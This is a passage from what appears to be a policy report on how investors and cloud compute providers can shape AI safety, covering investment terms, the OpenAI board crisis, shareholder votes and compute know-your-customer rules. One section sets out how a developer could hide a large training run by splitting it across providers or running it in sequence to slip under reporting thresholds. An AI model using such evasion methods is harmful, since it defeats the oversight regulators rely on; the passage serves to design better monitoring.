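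Commercial conditions on an investment can affect safety even if they never mention it. Suppose an investor will pay a developer $5 billion if its sales reach $40 billion by the end of the year, and the developer expects to sell $41 billion. Its safety team then asks for three more months to test a new model, which would reduce this year's sales by $2 billion. With the delay, the developer would miss the target and the investor would withhold the $5 billion. The condition therefore gives managers a stronger reason to refuse the extra testing.

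### Whether Anthropic could do without its investors

A company with enough cash can ignore such conditions. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it when it filed to go public. It then raised a record $81.3 billion in the public sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). An investor that withheld another $5 billion would hardly have changed Anthropic's research plans.

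That could change, because Anthropic has promised to spend far more money than it has. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at about $800 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $276.2 billion that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft as they deliver computing capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity. If sales fell sharply, Anthropic would need new money, and investors could then ask for a lot in return.

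The large cloud companies also have leverage over Anthropic because they help to sell its models. Their online marketplaces brought in about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue. The research firm PitchBook (2026) points out that if Amazon or Google reduced its commitment, both Anthropic's sales and its ability to attract investors would suffer.

But Amazon would also hurt itself by putting pressure on Anthropic. Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion in September 2026, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If that value fell by 10 percent, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on paper, roughly twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it in an average year.

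A holding this large makes an investor cautious only if the risks to the developer's value are big enough. Suppose extra testing would delay a model and reduce the developer's value by 3 percent, but would also prevent an accident that would halve its value. If the chance of the accident is 10 percent, the testing saves 5 percent of the value on average, so the investor should support it. If the chance is 2 percent, the testing saves only 1 percent, and the investor would make more money by opposing it. The investor might oppose testing that would benefit everyone else, since most of the damage from a serious accident could fall on other people.

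Outsiders may miss these interests if they read only one company's documents. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. The prospectus's sections on major holders and related parties cover holders of voting shares, so they leave out Amazon and Google, which may own up to 12 and 14.99 percent of the company, respectively, in non-voting shares.

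### What the Federal Trade Commission found

Before Anthropic published its contracts, the best evidence on investors' rights was the FTC staff report of January 2025. According to the report, the cloud companies had negotiated consultation and information rights, large shareholdings and, in some cases, a share of the AI developer's revenue. A cloud company with a revenue share gains from higher sales even before its stake in the developer rises in value.

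FTC staff were concerned mainly about competition. They warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, increase the cost of changing cloud provider, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about their partners. These concerns also matter for safety, because a developer that can't easily move its work elsewhere has more reason to accept an investor's requests, and an investor with detailed technical information will find it harder to claim it didn't know about a danger.

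The report describes contracts and information flows, but it does not show that any cloud company used its rights to change safety research. To establish influence, one would need to find a research plan that changed after a consultation.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

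Within three days, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Many employees expected to sell shares in a deal, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Reuters reported that some investors were considering suing the board.

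Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Stokel-Walker attributes Altman's return to the employees' revolt and heavy pressure from investors.

Microsoft's job offer and the employees' letter are public, but most of what is known about investors' private conversations with the directors comes from news reports with unnamed sources. The claim that investors forced the board to give way is therefore only a reasonable inference. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much more credible, because the company had the money and computers to let them continue their research. But the employees might have won without Microsoft, since other companies were eager to hire them.

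An independent review for OpenAI found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about safety, so the case does not support the common account that investors defeated a board that wanted more safety. But it shows that a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to enforce the decision if the staff and the main supplier of computing power oppose it. A board that tried to stop a dangerous release could face the same problem.

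### Funding that depended on restructuring

Investors' next attempt to influence OpenAI is better documented. OpenAI had capped investors' returns and kept its business under the nonprofit's control. In October 2024, it raised $6.6 billion from investors who, according to news reports, could ask for their money back if the company did not change this structure within two years.

The Japanese technology investor SoftBank announced a similar condition in April 2025. It said that it and its partners would invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

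This is clear evidence that an investor pressed OpenAI to restructure, but not that the pressure caused the restructuring. OpenAI's managers also wanted a more conventional company because they thought it would help them raise much more money. The condition probably made it more costly for them to delay or drop the plan.

SoftBank and the other investors did not decide the final terms alone. In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. After discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

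The October 2025 settlement turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation and gave investors ordinary shares. Microsoft received about 27 percent of the company, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent. Despite its smaller stake, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director under a memorandum with California's attorney general.

The memorandum also gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to require changes in safety procedures. The committee can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power is more directly tied to safety than any of the payment terms Rijo describes at Anthropic, and OpenAI granted it in an agreement with a state official rather than an investor.

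The committee still has to be willing to use its power. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, initially decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, which should make it easier for him to refuse a release.

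### What investors did when company leaders called for slower development

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies publicly supported slower AI development. An investor that cared only about near-term sales might have objected, while one worried about safety might have offered to accept lower returns.

When Anthropic listed its shares two months later, investors put more money into them than into any previous listing, and the price rose on the first day. This is the clearest evidence that the calls for slower development did not deter many of them.

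But investors' purchases do not show that they would accept a slowdown. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Its central business plan was to use AI to improve AI, and it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understated both the dangers and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. An investor who read it could reasonably have expected rapid development to continue.

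Some shareholders objected to the sale, though not because of the proposed slowdown. In October, SOC Investment Group, which campaigns on corporate governance, asked Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan and Morgan Stanley to postpone it. In November the group criticised the company's operations and governance and urged pension funds to be cautious, but the banks went ahead with the sale.

A better test would be to see whether investors sell their shares, vote against the directors or withhold a payment when a company decides on its own to delay a profitable model for safety reasons.

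### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders of a listed US company can put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting if they meet certain conditions. Most proposals ask the board for a report, and the board can usually ignore the result. A large vote in favor may still embarrass the directors or persuade them to negotiate.

SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* lists new proposals for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to disclose how much revenue their AI products generate and how much they would need to earn a competitive return on their investment. If a company's figures were poor, investors might press it to build fewer data centres, which could slow capabilities research, but they might just as well press it to release products faster.

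Earlier shareholder proposals dealt more directly with safety. In December 2023, Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, asked Microsoft to report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI, including risks to public welfare. The proposal received about 21 percent of the vote. In 2024, the AFL-CIO, an American trade union federation, asked Apple and Netflix to report on their use of AI and any ethical guidelines they had adopted. That proposal received about 37.5 percent of the vote at Apple and 43 percent at Netflix.

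| Company | Year of vote | Request | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2023 | Report on AI misinformation risks | About 21% |
| Apple | 2024 | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | About 37.5% |
| Netflix | 2024 | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | About 43% |

These figures are high for proposals that management opposed, and they suggest that many large funds will support requests for information. They are weaker evidence that the funds would support a limit on research. None of the three proposals asked a company to spend more on safety research or dealt with the loss of human control over AI. Apple and Netflix are also mainly users of AI rather than leading developers.

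At Anthropic, shareholders would find it almost impossible to pass a proposal that the founders oppose, because the founders' special share also counts in votes on shareholder proposals. If the founders cast all their votes against a proposal and 80 percent of the other votes supported it, the proposal would receive only 40 percent of the total vote. A report on the vote should therefore separate the founders' votes from everyone else's.

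A proposal on safety could ask companies to disclose the share of their research compute that goes to safety, a figure Anthropic has already published voluntarily. The request would be specific and wouldn't tell managers which projects to choose. Investors could then compare companies, if they all used the same definition of safety research.

### Investors' duty to their clients

Pension trustees and fund managers must act loyally and prudently on behalf of the people whose savings they manage. Some critics conclude that they are not allowed to accept lower returns for the sake of AI safety.

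Two US rulings give some support to the view that trustees of workplace pension plans must act only for savers' financial benefit. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the Supreme Court took the "benefits" that trustees must pursue to mean financial benefits. In January 2025, a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty by letting the environmental and social aims of BlackRock, an investment manager, influence its pension plan. He later awarded no damages because the savers had not proved a financial loss. A pension trustee who supported AI safety for purely moral reasons would therefore be taking a legal risk.

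Much of an AI company's safety spending protects the value of its investors' stake. A developer that releases a dangerous model may face lawsuits, lose customers or have to withdraw its product. A prudent investor should ask about that risk, just as it would ask an oil company about the risks of its drilling. An investor's duty to its clients permits such questions, though it forbids spending their money on unrelated causes.

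Safety measures that cost the developer more than they save it are harder to justify. One argument for them relies on the idea of a "universal owner", which James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). A large pension fund owns a small share of almost every listed company. If one company profits by harming the others, the fund can lose more on the rest of its portfolio than it gains from that company.

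Suppose a fund owns 0.1 percent of every listed company, including an AI developer. Delaying a model for testing would reduce the developer's value by $50 billion but save the other companies $80 billion in expected damage. The fund would lose $50 million on the developer and gain $80 million on the others, leaving its clients $30 million better off. An investor that owned only the developer would want the model released immediately.

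The law firm Freshfields considered this kind of reasoning in *A Legal Framework for Impact* (2021), a study of 11 jurisdictions. It concluded that the law generally allows investors to try to improve social or environmental conditions if this would help them meet their financial goals, and may sometimes require them to consider doing so. On this view, a diversified fund can support the delay without giving up any of its clients' money.

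The argument covers only harm that reduces the fund's returns, so it may leave out damage to people who own no shares. A company that manages many funds owes a separate duty to the clients of each one. It could support the delay on behalf of a fund that holds the whole market, but would have trouble justifying the same vote for a fund that holds only AI companies.

Universal owners also have a reason to leave the work to others. If a campaign for the delay costs $1 million and has a 2 percent chance of success, the fund in the example can expect to gain only $600,000, so running the campaign alone would waste its clients' money. If ten such funds shared the cost, each would pay $100,000 for an expected gain of $600,000. Their lawyers would have to check whether competition law allowed them to campaign together.

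The directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom than its investors, because the law requires them to weigh other people's interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argues that Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors had to accept it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. A pension fund that owns shares in Anthropic does not get this freedom, but it can buy the shares knowing that Anthropic's directors have it.

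### Venture firms' voluntary commitments

Venture investors could have more influence than pension funds because they often invest when a company is small and needs the money. In November 2023, more than 35 venture firms signed responsible AI commitments drawn up by Responsible Innovation Labs, a US nonprofit, with encouragement from the US Commerce Department. They agreed to encourage the companies they fund to build internal support for responsible AI, be transparent, forecast risks and benefits, test products for safety, and keep improving.

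The commitments are voluntary, carry no penalty, and leave a lot to judgment. A firm could claim to have encouraged testing after mentioning it once at a board meeting, or it could refuse to invest until it had seen the results.

There is no good public evidence that the commitments changed how companies test their products. Comparing companies funded by signatories with other companies would not isolate the effect of the commitments, since cautious investors may have been more likely to sign. It would be better to compare the companies that signatories funded before November 2023 with those they funded afterward, and to check whether testing increased more than it did among companies funded by investors that never signed.

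Competition among investors probably weakens the commitments. A founder with offers from five funds can choose the one that asks the fewest questions, and the funds know this. A fund therefore has more influence when it leads an investment that few others want than when it is trying to invest in a popular AI company.

Some venture investors object that detailed safety requirements would favour large companies, which can afford the staff to meet them. A start-up that adds a chatbot to its accounting software should not have to run the same tests as a company that trains the most advanced models. Investors could address this objection by basing the tests on what the product can do.

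A venture firm could make its promise easier to check by publishing how many of its investment agreements mention safety testing and how often it has seen the results. It would not have to name the companies.

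## What compute providers can see, refuse and supply

A compute provider may rent out thousands of chips without knowing what the customer does with them, whereas a venture firm knows which company it is backing. This only partly excuses the provider, because it can measure the size of a customer's job well and can often tell whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one. But it cannot tell what the model learned from, or whether anyone tested it for dangers, without reading the customer's code and data.

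### What a provider's records show

For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) read the privacy policies of large and small providers and held six interviews with providers to find out what they already record. The table groups these records by how much they reveal.

| Record | Examples | What it helps to establish | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, address, bank card, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Customers can fake much of it |
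| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The largest job the customer could have run | Very hard to falsify |
| Measurements of the whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the customer is training a model | Customers can disguise it, but lose efficiency |
| Measurements inside each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | The same, more precisely | As above, and only some providers collect it |
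| Code and data | Training data, test results | What the model is and how the customer tested it | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

Training a large model leaves a fairly distinctive pattern. Tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate for weeks and exchange data with each other in regular ways, but they send little to the internet. Software can learn to recognise such patterns, and in one set of experiments it told ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. But the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, and real customers' work would be more varied.

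Even software that is 95 percent accurate could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider screens 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs that it has to report, and the software is right about 95 percent of each kind. It will flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs, so the provider would need to question customers before it reported anyone.

None of these records would help a provider work out how much of its compute goes to safety research. A safety team that trains a deceptive model for an experiment may use chips in the same way as a company training a commercial chatbot. The provider has to ask its customers what the compute is for, and it has no easy way to check their answers.

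Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' data, and hospitals and banks depend on that promise. Heim and colleagues therefore reject giving providers direct access to code. They hope instead for "confidential computing", in which a sealed part of the chip runs the customer's program and produces a proof of what it ran. A developer could then prove, without revealing the model, that it had run a particular safety test. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated this method in working data centres.

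### A training run of 10^26 operations

The US government has used 10^26 operations (additions and multiplications) as a threshold for very large training runs. At 40 percent of its theoretical maximum, Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, would deliver about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

- The run takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
- Dividing by 3,600 gives about 69 million chip-hours.
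- To finish in 100 days, or 2,400 hours, the customer needs about 29,000 chips.

At $3 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $208 million. Heim and colleagues estimate that the same run needs about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or nearly 130 million chip-hours. Their total is higher because their figures imply that each chip does about half as much useful work as in the example. With newer chips two and a half times as fast as the one in the example, the run would need under 12,000 chips instead of 29,000.

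Under any of these assumptions, the provider would notice. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that customers usually have to negotiate orders this large with a sales team and reserve the chips in advance. The provider therefore learns about the job before it begins, when it can still ask questions or refuse the order.

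The bill gives only an upper limit on the size of the training run. Developers also use rented chips for trial runs and failed experiments, so the total can be two to four times what the final training run uses. A customer that bought 69 million chip-hours, enough for 10^26 operations, may have trained a model with only a quarter to half that many.

### How a customer could hide the run

A customer that wanted to avoid attention could split the work equally among three providers and use them all at once. Each provider would see about 9,600 chips in use for 100 days and 3.3 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. The three sites would have to keep exchanging data over long distances, which would probably slow the training.

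The customer could also use the providers one after another, moving the partly trained model each time. Each provider would then supply 29,000 chips for about 33 days. Again, none would see more than a third of the total operations, but each would see chips working at the full rate of a run that crosses the threshold, so Heim and colleagues want providers to track operations per second as well as total operations.

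They also argue that splitting is less practical than it sounds. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the government sets the threshold just above the present generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep the next generation hidden, and few companies have enough chips. This is a good argument for models far above the threshold, but a developer would need only two providers to hide a model slightly above it.

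Providers could catch both kinds of splitting by comparing their customer lists, but competition law may restrict what they can share. Egan and Heim ask the US authorities to publish guidance, noting that the authorities have already said well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to be a problem. Cryptographic methods let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. These methods would fail if a customer used a different shell company for each contract, unless the providers found out who owned the shells.

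A cloud company that builds its own AI models could learn a lot about a rival's plans from such a list. It would be safer for providers to report large customers to a public body that adds up the totals and keeps them confidential.

### Egan and Heim's know-your-customer proposal

A know-your-customer rule requires a supplier to establish who its customers are and, for large orders, what they are doing. Banks have followed such rules for decades to prevent money laundering. Egan and Heim propose a version for compute that would apply only above a threshold, initially set at about the amount used to train the leading models of 2023.

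1. Identify the customer, its directors and its "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately control it or own at least a quarter of it, and check the details against official registers.
2. Ask for a general description of what the compute is for, and investigate anyone to whom the customer sublets it.
3. Watch for changes, such as a customer that said it would run a finished model but seems to be training a new one.
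4. Report high-risk customers to the government. These could include companies under US sanctions, companies with unclear funding, and anyone asking for far more compute than the leading models need.
5. Keep records, share warnings with other providers, and refuse customers whom the law excludes.

If a customer's total grows gradually, the provider would get warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. At 100 percent, it would have to complete the checks or end the customer's access. In the three-way split described above, each provider sees only 33 percent, so none would get even the first warning.

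A new unit in the US Commerce Department would run the scheme and would need to be willing to impose penalties. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Customers then began splitting their deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, as an AI developer might split a training run.

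The scheme would be cheap compared with the banking rules, because in 2023 it would have affected only a handful of customers. It would lose that advantage if the threshold stayed fixed. Egan and Heim estimate that training compute doubles every six to 12 months. At that pace, the largest runs would have grown about nine- to 80-fold by the end of 2026, and many more customers would exceed the threshold. Egan and Heim therefore want it reviewed regularly. Reviews could also lower the threshold if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute.

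Some dangerous models already need very little compute. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss small specialised models that could help someone design a chemical or biological weapon. A threshold low enough to catch them would also cover thousands of harmless customers, so governments need other safeguards against these models.

### The four roles proposed by Heim and colleagues

Heim and colleagues include customer checks in a broader scheme in which providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, as banks and airlines already do in their industries. The scheme would give providers four roles.

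As securers, providers would protect customers' models from theft. Good providers can already stop most opportunistic criminals, but probably not a well-resourced state's hacking groups.

As record keepers, compute providers would store basic information about who used how much compute. Investigators could use it after an accident to trace the developer. Providers already collect most of this information, so the role mainly requires rules about how long they keep it and who may see it.

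As verifiers, compute providers would check customers' statements against the records. If a developer claimed to have trained five small models and no large one, the provider could check whether the pattern of use was consistent with that. It could spot-check most large customers and monitor the riskiest continuously.

As enforcers, compute providers would limit or stop a customer's access, for example until the customer showed that it had notified the government of a large training run. Providers can easily close an account, but they cannot yet block a single model without seeing the customer's code or data.

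The scheme depends on the provider being independent of the developer, but often the provider is not. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be checking itself. A cloud company that owns shares in a developer also has a reason to overlook problems. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers, and a register of advanced chips so that the government knows who has them. Without these measures, the scheme would bind the developers that rent their machines but largely miss some of the biggest developers.

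### What has become of the proposals in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 adopted part of this approach. It directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models. It also required the owners of the largest computing clusters to disclose where the clusters were.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). As the law firm Blank Rome explains, the rule would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any they knew to be training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It would also have allowed the department to restrict access for particular people or countries.

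A provider could not have escaped the reporting duty by deliberately staying ignorant. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, "knowledge" included awareness that something was highly probable, which officials could infer from wilful blindness. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the draft left the technical definition of a reportable model to the Commerce Secretary. Providers therefore could not tell exactly which customers they would have to report.

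The draft differed from Egan and Heim's proposal in two important ways. It covered foreign customers of every size, and it did not cover Americans. A cloud company would have had to identify a shop in Lisbon that rented a single server, but not a Californian start-up that rented 29,000 chips. (The executive order did require American developers to report their own large training runs.)

Many of the objections concerned this breadth. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the aim but argued the rule would be ineffective. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) raised concerns about collecting and disclosing user information. The i2Coalition, an industry group, asked the department to reconsider. A scheme limited to the largest customers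 would avoid much of the privacy problem, since those customers are nearly all companies.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The customer checks also rested on an order from Trump's first term, but the draft rule had still not become law in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation. A more modest bill, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

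California came closer to covering domestic customers when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to record the identity, means of payment and business purpose of any customer using enough compute to train a model the bill covered, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. Operators would also have had to keep records for the state's attorney general and be able to promptly shut down the customer's training or use of models.

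Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. California's narrower 2025 law, Senate Bill 53, puts duties on developers but leaves out the customer checks.

The cluster provisions also had a gap, because they applied only to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of 29,000 H100 chips reaches about 2.9 × 10^19 at the precision commonly used for training, less than a third of the threshold. Its operator could have hosted the whole 10^26-operation run in 100 days without having to check the customer. Biden's order used the same threshold for reporting clusters, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that it would have missed some clusters able to train the most advanced models.

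The first binding US rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Since 2009, the government had held that renting out computing capacity was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access.

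The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a lot of compute to companies based in certain countries, including China and others under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns them. Centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

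The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Because the rule counts capacity rather than total use, a customer gains nothing by switching providers. The rule also adds together the capacity of data centres linked to work as one. A Chinese company would need at least 39 unlinked centres to use 29,000 H100s without triggering the rule.

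Critics of compute rules often warn that customers will move abroad. That would be a serious problem for a rule that covered only one country's data centres, because customers can use a distant machine almost as easily as a nearby one. The November rule reduces the problem by applying to American chips wherever they are. It works only while the best chips depend on American technology, and it gives Chinese companies another reason to develop their own.

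| Role | Nearest US legal measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Biden's order made developers, not providers, report how they protected their models | Revoked |
| Record keeper | Customer records under the January 2024 draft and SB 1047 | Not adopted; vetoed |
| Verifier | Checks on customers' ownership under the November 2026 rule | In force, for national security |
| Enforcer | Shutdown capability under SB 1047; export licences | Vetoed; in force |

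The part of Egan and Heim's plan that restricts foreign rivals has therefore made more progress than the part that deals with safety at home. If an American developer rents 29,000 chips for a reckless project, no measure in the table that is now in force requires the provider to ask about it.

### Refusing service

A provider can already refuse a customer without a new law. Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets it suspend customers who break the terms, and end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. Its acceptable use policy forbids illegal activity, violating other people's rights and encouraging serious harm. Microsoft has similar rules. But large AI developers negotiate their own contracts, which probably make it much harder for the provider to end the agreement.

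Providers sometimes use these powers. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, after finding 98 posts that it said encouraged violence. Amazon could establish the facts fairly easily because the posts were public. Parler was back online with another host about five weeks later.

Microsoft's dispute over the Israeli military's use of its technology is more useful for judging what a provider can know about private work. In May 2025, after some of its staff protested, Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

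In August, the *Guardian* and two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September, the company's president, Brad Smith, announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

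Microsoft said it had not read the customer's data. It had relied on its own business records, which showed that the ministry used AI services and how much storage it used in the Netherlands. These records were enough to support the story once journalists had told the company what to look for. Microsoft could have examined them earlier, so it didn't know partly because it hadn't checked. In its defence, a large amount of stored data could also be ordinary backups, and the journalists had sources inside the Israeli military that Microsoft lacked.

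The case is also mixed evidence of providers' willingness to refuse service. Microsoft gave up some business with a government customer, which many suppliers would not do. But it acted only after press coverage and protests, and it continued to provide other services to the Israeli military, including cybersecurity. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre soon after the August article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, so Microsoft may have ended only its own part in the surveillance.

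Refusing an AI developer could have a larger effect, because storage for recordings is much easier to find than 29,000 free chips. It would also cost the provider far more, since the example training run would bring in $208 million in 100 days. A provider that owned shares in the developer would have a second reason to keep quiet. One dispute about surveillance can't show what a cloud company would do in that position.

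Providers should not be free to refuse any customer they choose. A cloud company that builds its own models could use safety as a pretext to cut off a competitor, which might lose months of work before a court heard the case. Heim and colleagues call for a process of appeal and correction when providers enforce government rules, and the same protection makes sense when providers enforce their own. Unless the danger was immediate, a provider could give written reasons and pause only the disputed job while an outsider reviewed those reasons.

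### Supplying compute to outside researchers

Providers can also support safety research by supplying compute to people who could not otherwise afford it. Governments do this through public clusters. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024, led by the National Science Foundation. Its first priorities included research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, along with health care and the environment. The pilot relied partly on gifts from companies. Nvidia promised $30 million worth of computing and software, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits.

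Britain's equivalent is the AI Research Resource. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. If each chip delivered 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take the whole machine about 530 days. The machine is more than adequate for studying existing models, but British academics could not use it to repeat a leading company's training run without shutting out all other users for that time. The UK government plans to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

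Cloud credits are usually much smaller. At $3 per chip-hour, Amazon's offer of up to £5 million in credits to the UK's Alignment Project would buy about 2.2 million chip-hours, or 3 percent of the example training run. If all 60 projects shared the credits equally, each could use eight chips for about six months.

Whether that is enough depends on the experiment. A team that adjusts a freely downloadable model to see whether its safety training survives might need eight chips for a week, which would cost about $4,000. A team that wants to know how different training methods affect a model's honesty may have to train several models from scratch. If each takes 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the example run, ten would cost about $21 million, many times the Alignment Project's largest grant.

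Evidence on how often a lack of compute holds researchers back is mixed, and little of it concerns safety research. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), and about two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing clusters three out of five or lower. Academics who struggled to get chips may have been more likely to respond, and dissatisfaction does not prove that anyone abandoned a project.

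By contrast, in Musser and colleagues' larger survey of more than 400 AI researchers, *The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023), more respondents would have spent extra money on skilled people than on compute. But they answered before the release of ChatGPT, when the gap between universities and companies was smaller. Compute would also hardly have helped the researchers in Bo and colleagues' survey who wanted to study people.

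Compute probably limits one valuable kind of safety research, which requires training large models, and matters much less elsewhere. The operators of a public cluster could test this by following up with applicants who narrowly missed getting access. If most of them carried on with smaller models and reached conclusions similar to those of applicants who got access, the shortage would be less serious than researchers believe.

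More compute would also not give outsiders access to a developer's unreleased models or usage records. A cloud provider usually has no right to share these, even when it stores them.

Compute credits may cost a provider much less than their list price, because the provider can let researchers run small experiments on machines that would otherwise be idle. But the expensive training experiments need thousands of chips together for days or weeks, so to support them, a provider would have to reserve machines that it could rent to a paying developer.

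## How to write a safety condition and check that it is met

Investors, foundations and cloud companies can ask researchers to meet conditions in return for money or donated compute. They have few safety conditions to copy, because the published terms of the largest AI investments mostly concern sales, chip deliveries and exclusivity.

### The parts of a condition

A workable safety condition specifies what the recipient must do, how to measure it, who verifies it, what follows a breach, and what the parties publish. If an investment agreement instead has an AI developer promise to "test its models responsibly before release", the developer could run one quick test and release the model the next day, and the investor could not prove a breach.

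The requirement should name an activity, an amount and a date. For example, it could require the developer to test every model that took more than 10^25 operations to train for the ability to carry out a cyberattack without human help, and to finish at least 30 days before release. The developer then knows which models need the test and can't count a test run after launch.

Requirements to disclose risks need particular care, because a frank applicant may lose the grant. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) discusses funders that ask applicants how their projects will affect society, including the US National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation. These funders ask mostly about public benefit, so applicants have little reason to mention harms. In one British experiment, nanoscience researchers had to submit a register of risks with their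 grant applications, and most listed fairly minor risks, such as those to laboratory safety.

Applicants will probably answer more frankly if a funder chooses proposals on merit before discussing their risks. The EU's Horizon 2020 programme usually worked in this order. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts*, two or more outside experts screened proposals for ethics issues after other reviewers had scored the science.

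To make the requirement measurable, the agreement has to specify a unit, a total, a period and the records the figures will come from. A developer that can choose the records afterwards will tend to choose ones that make it look good.

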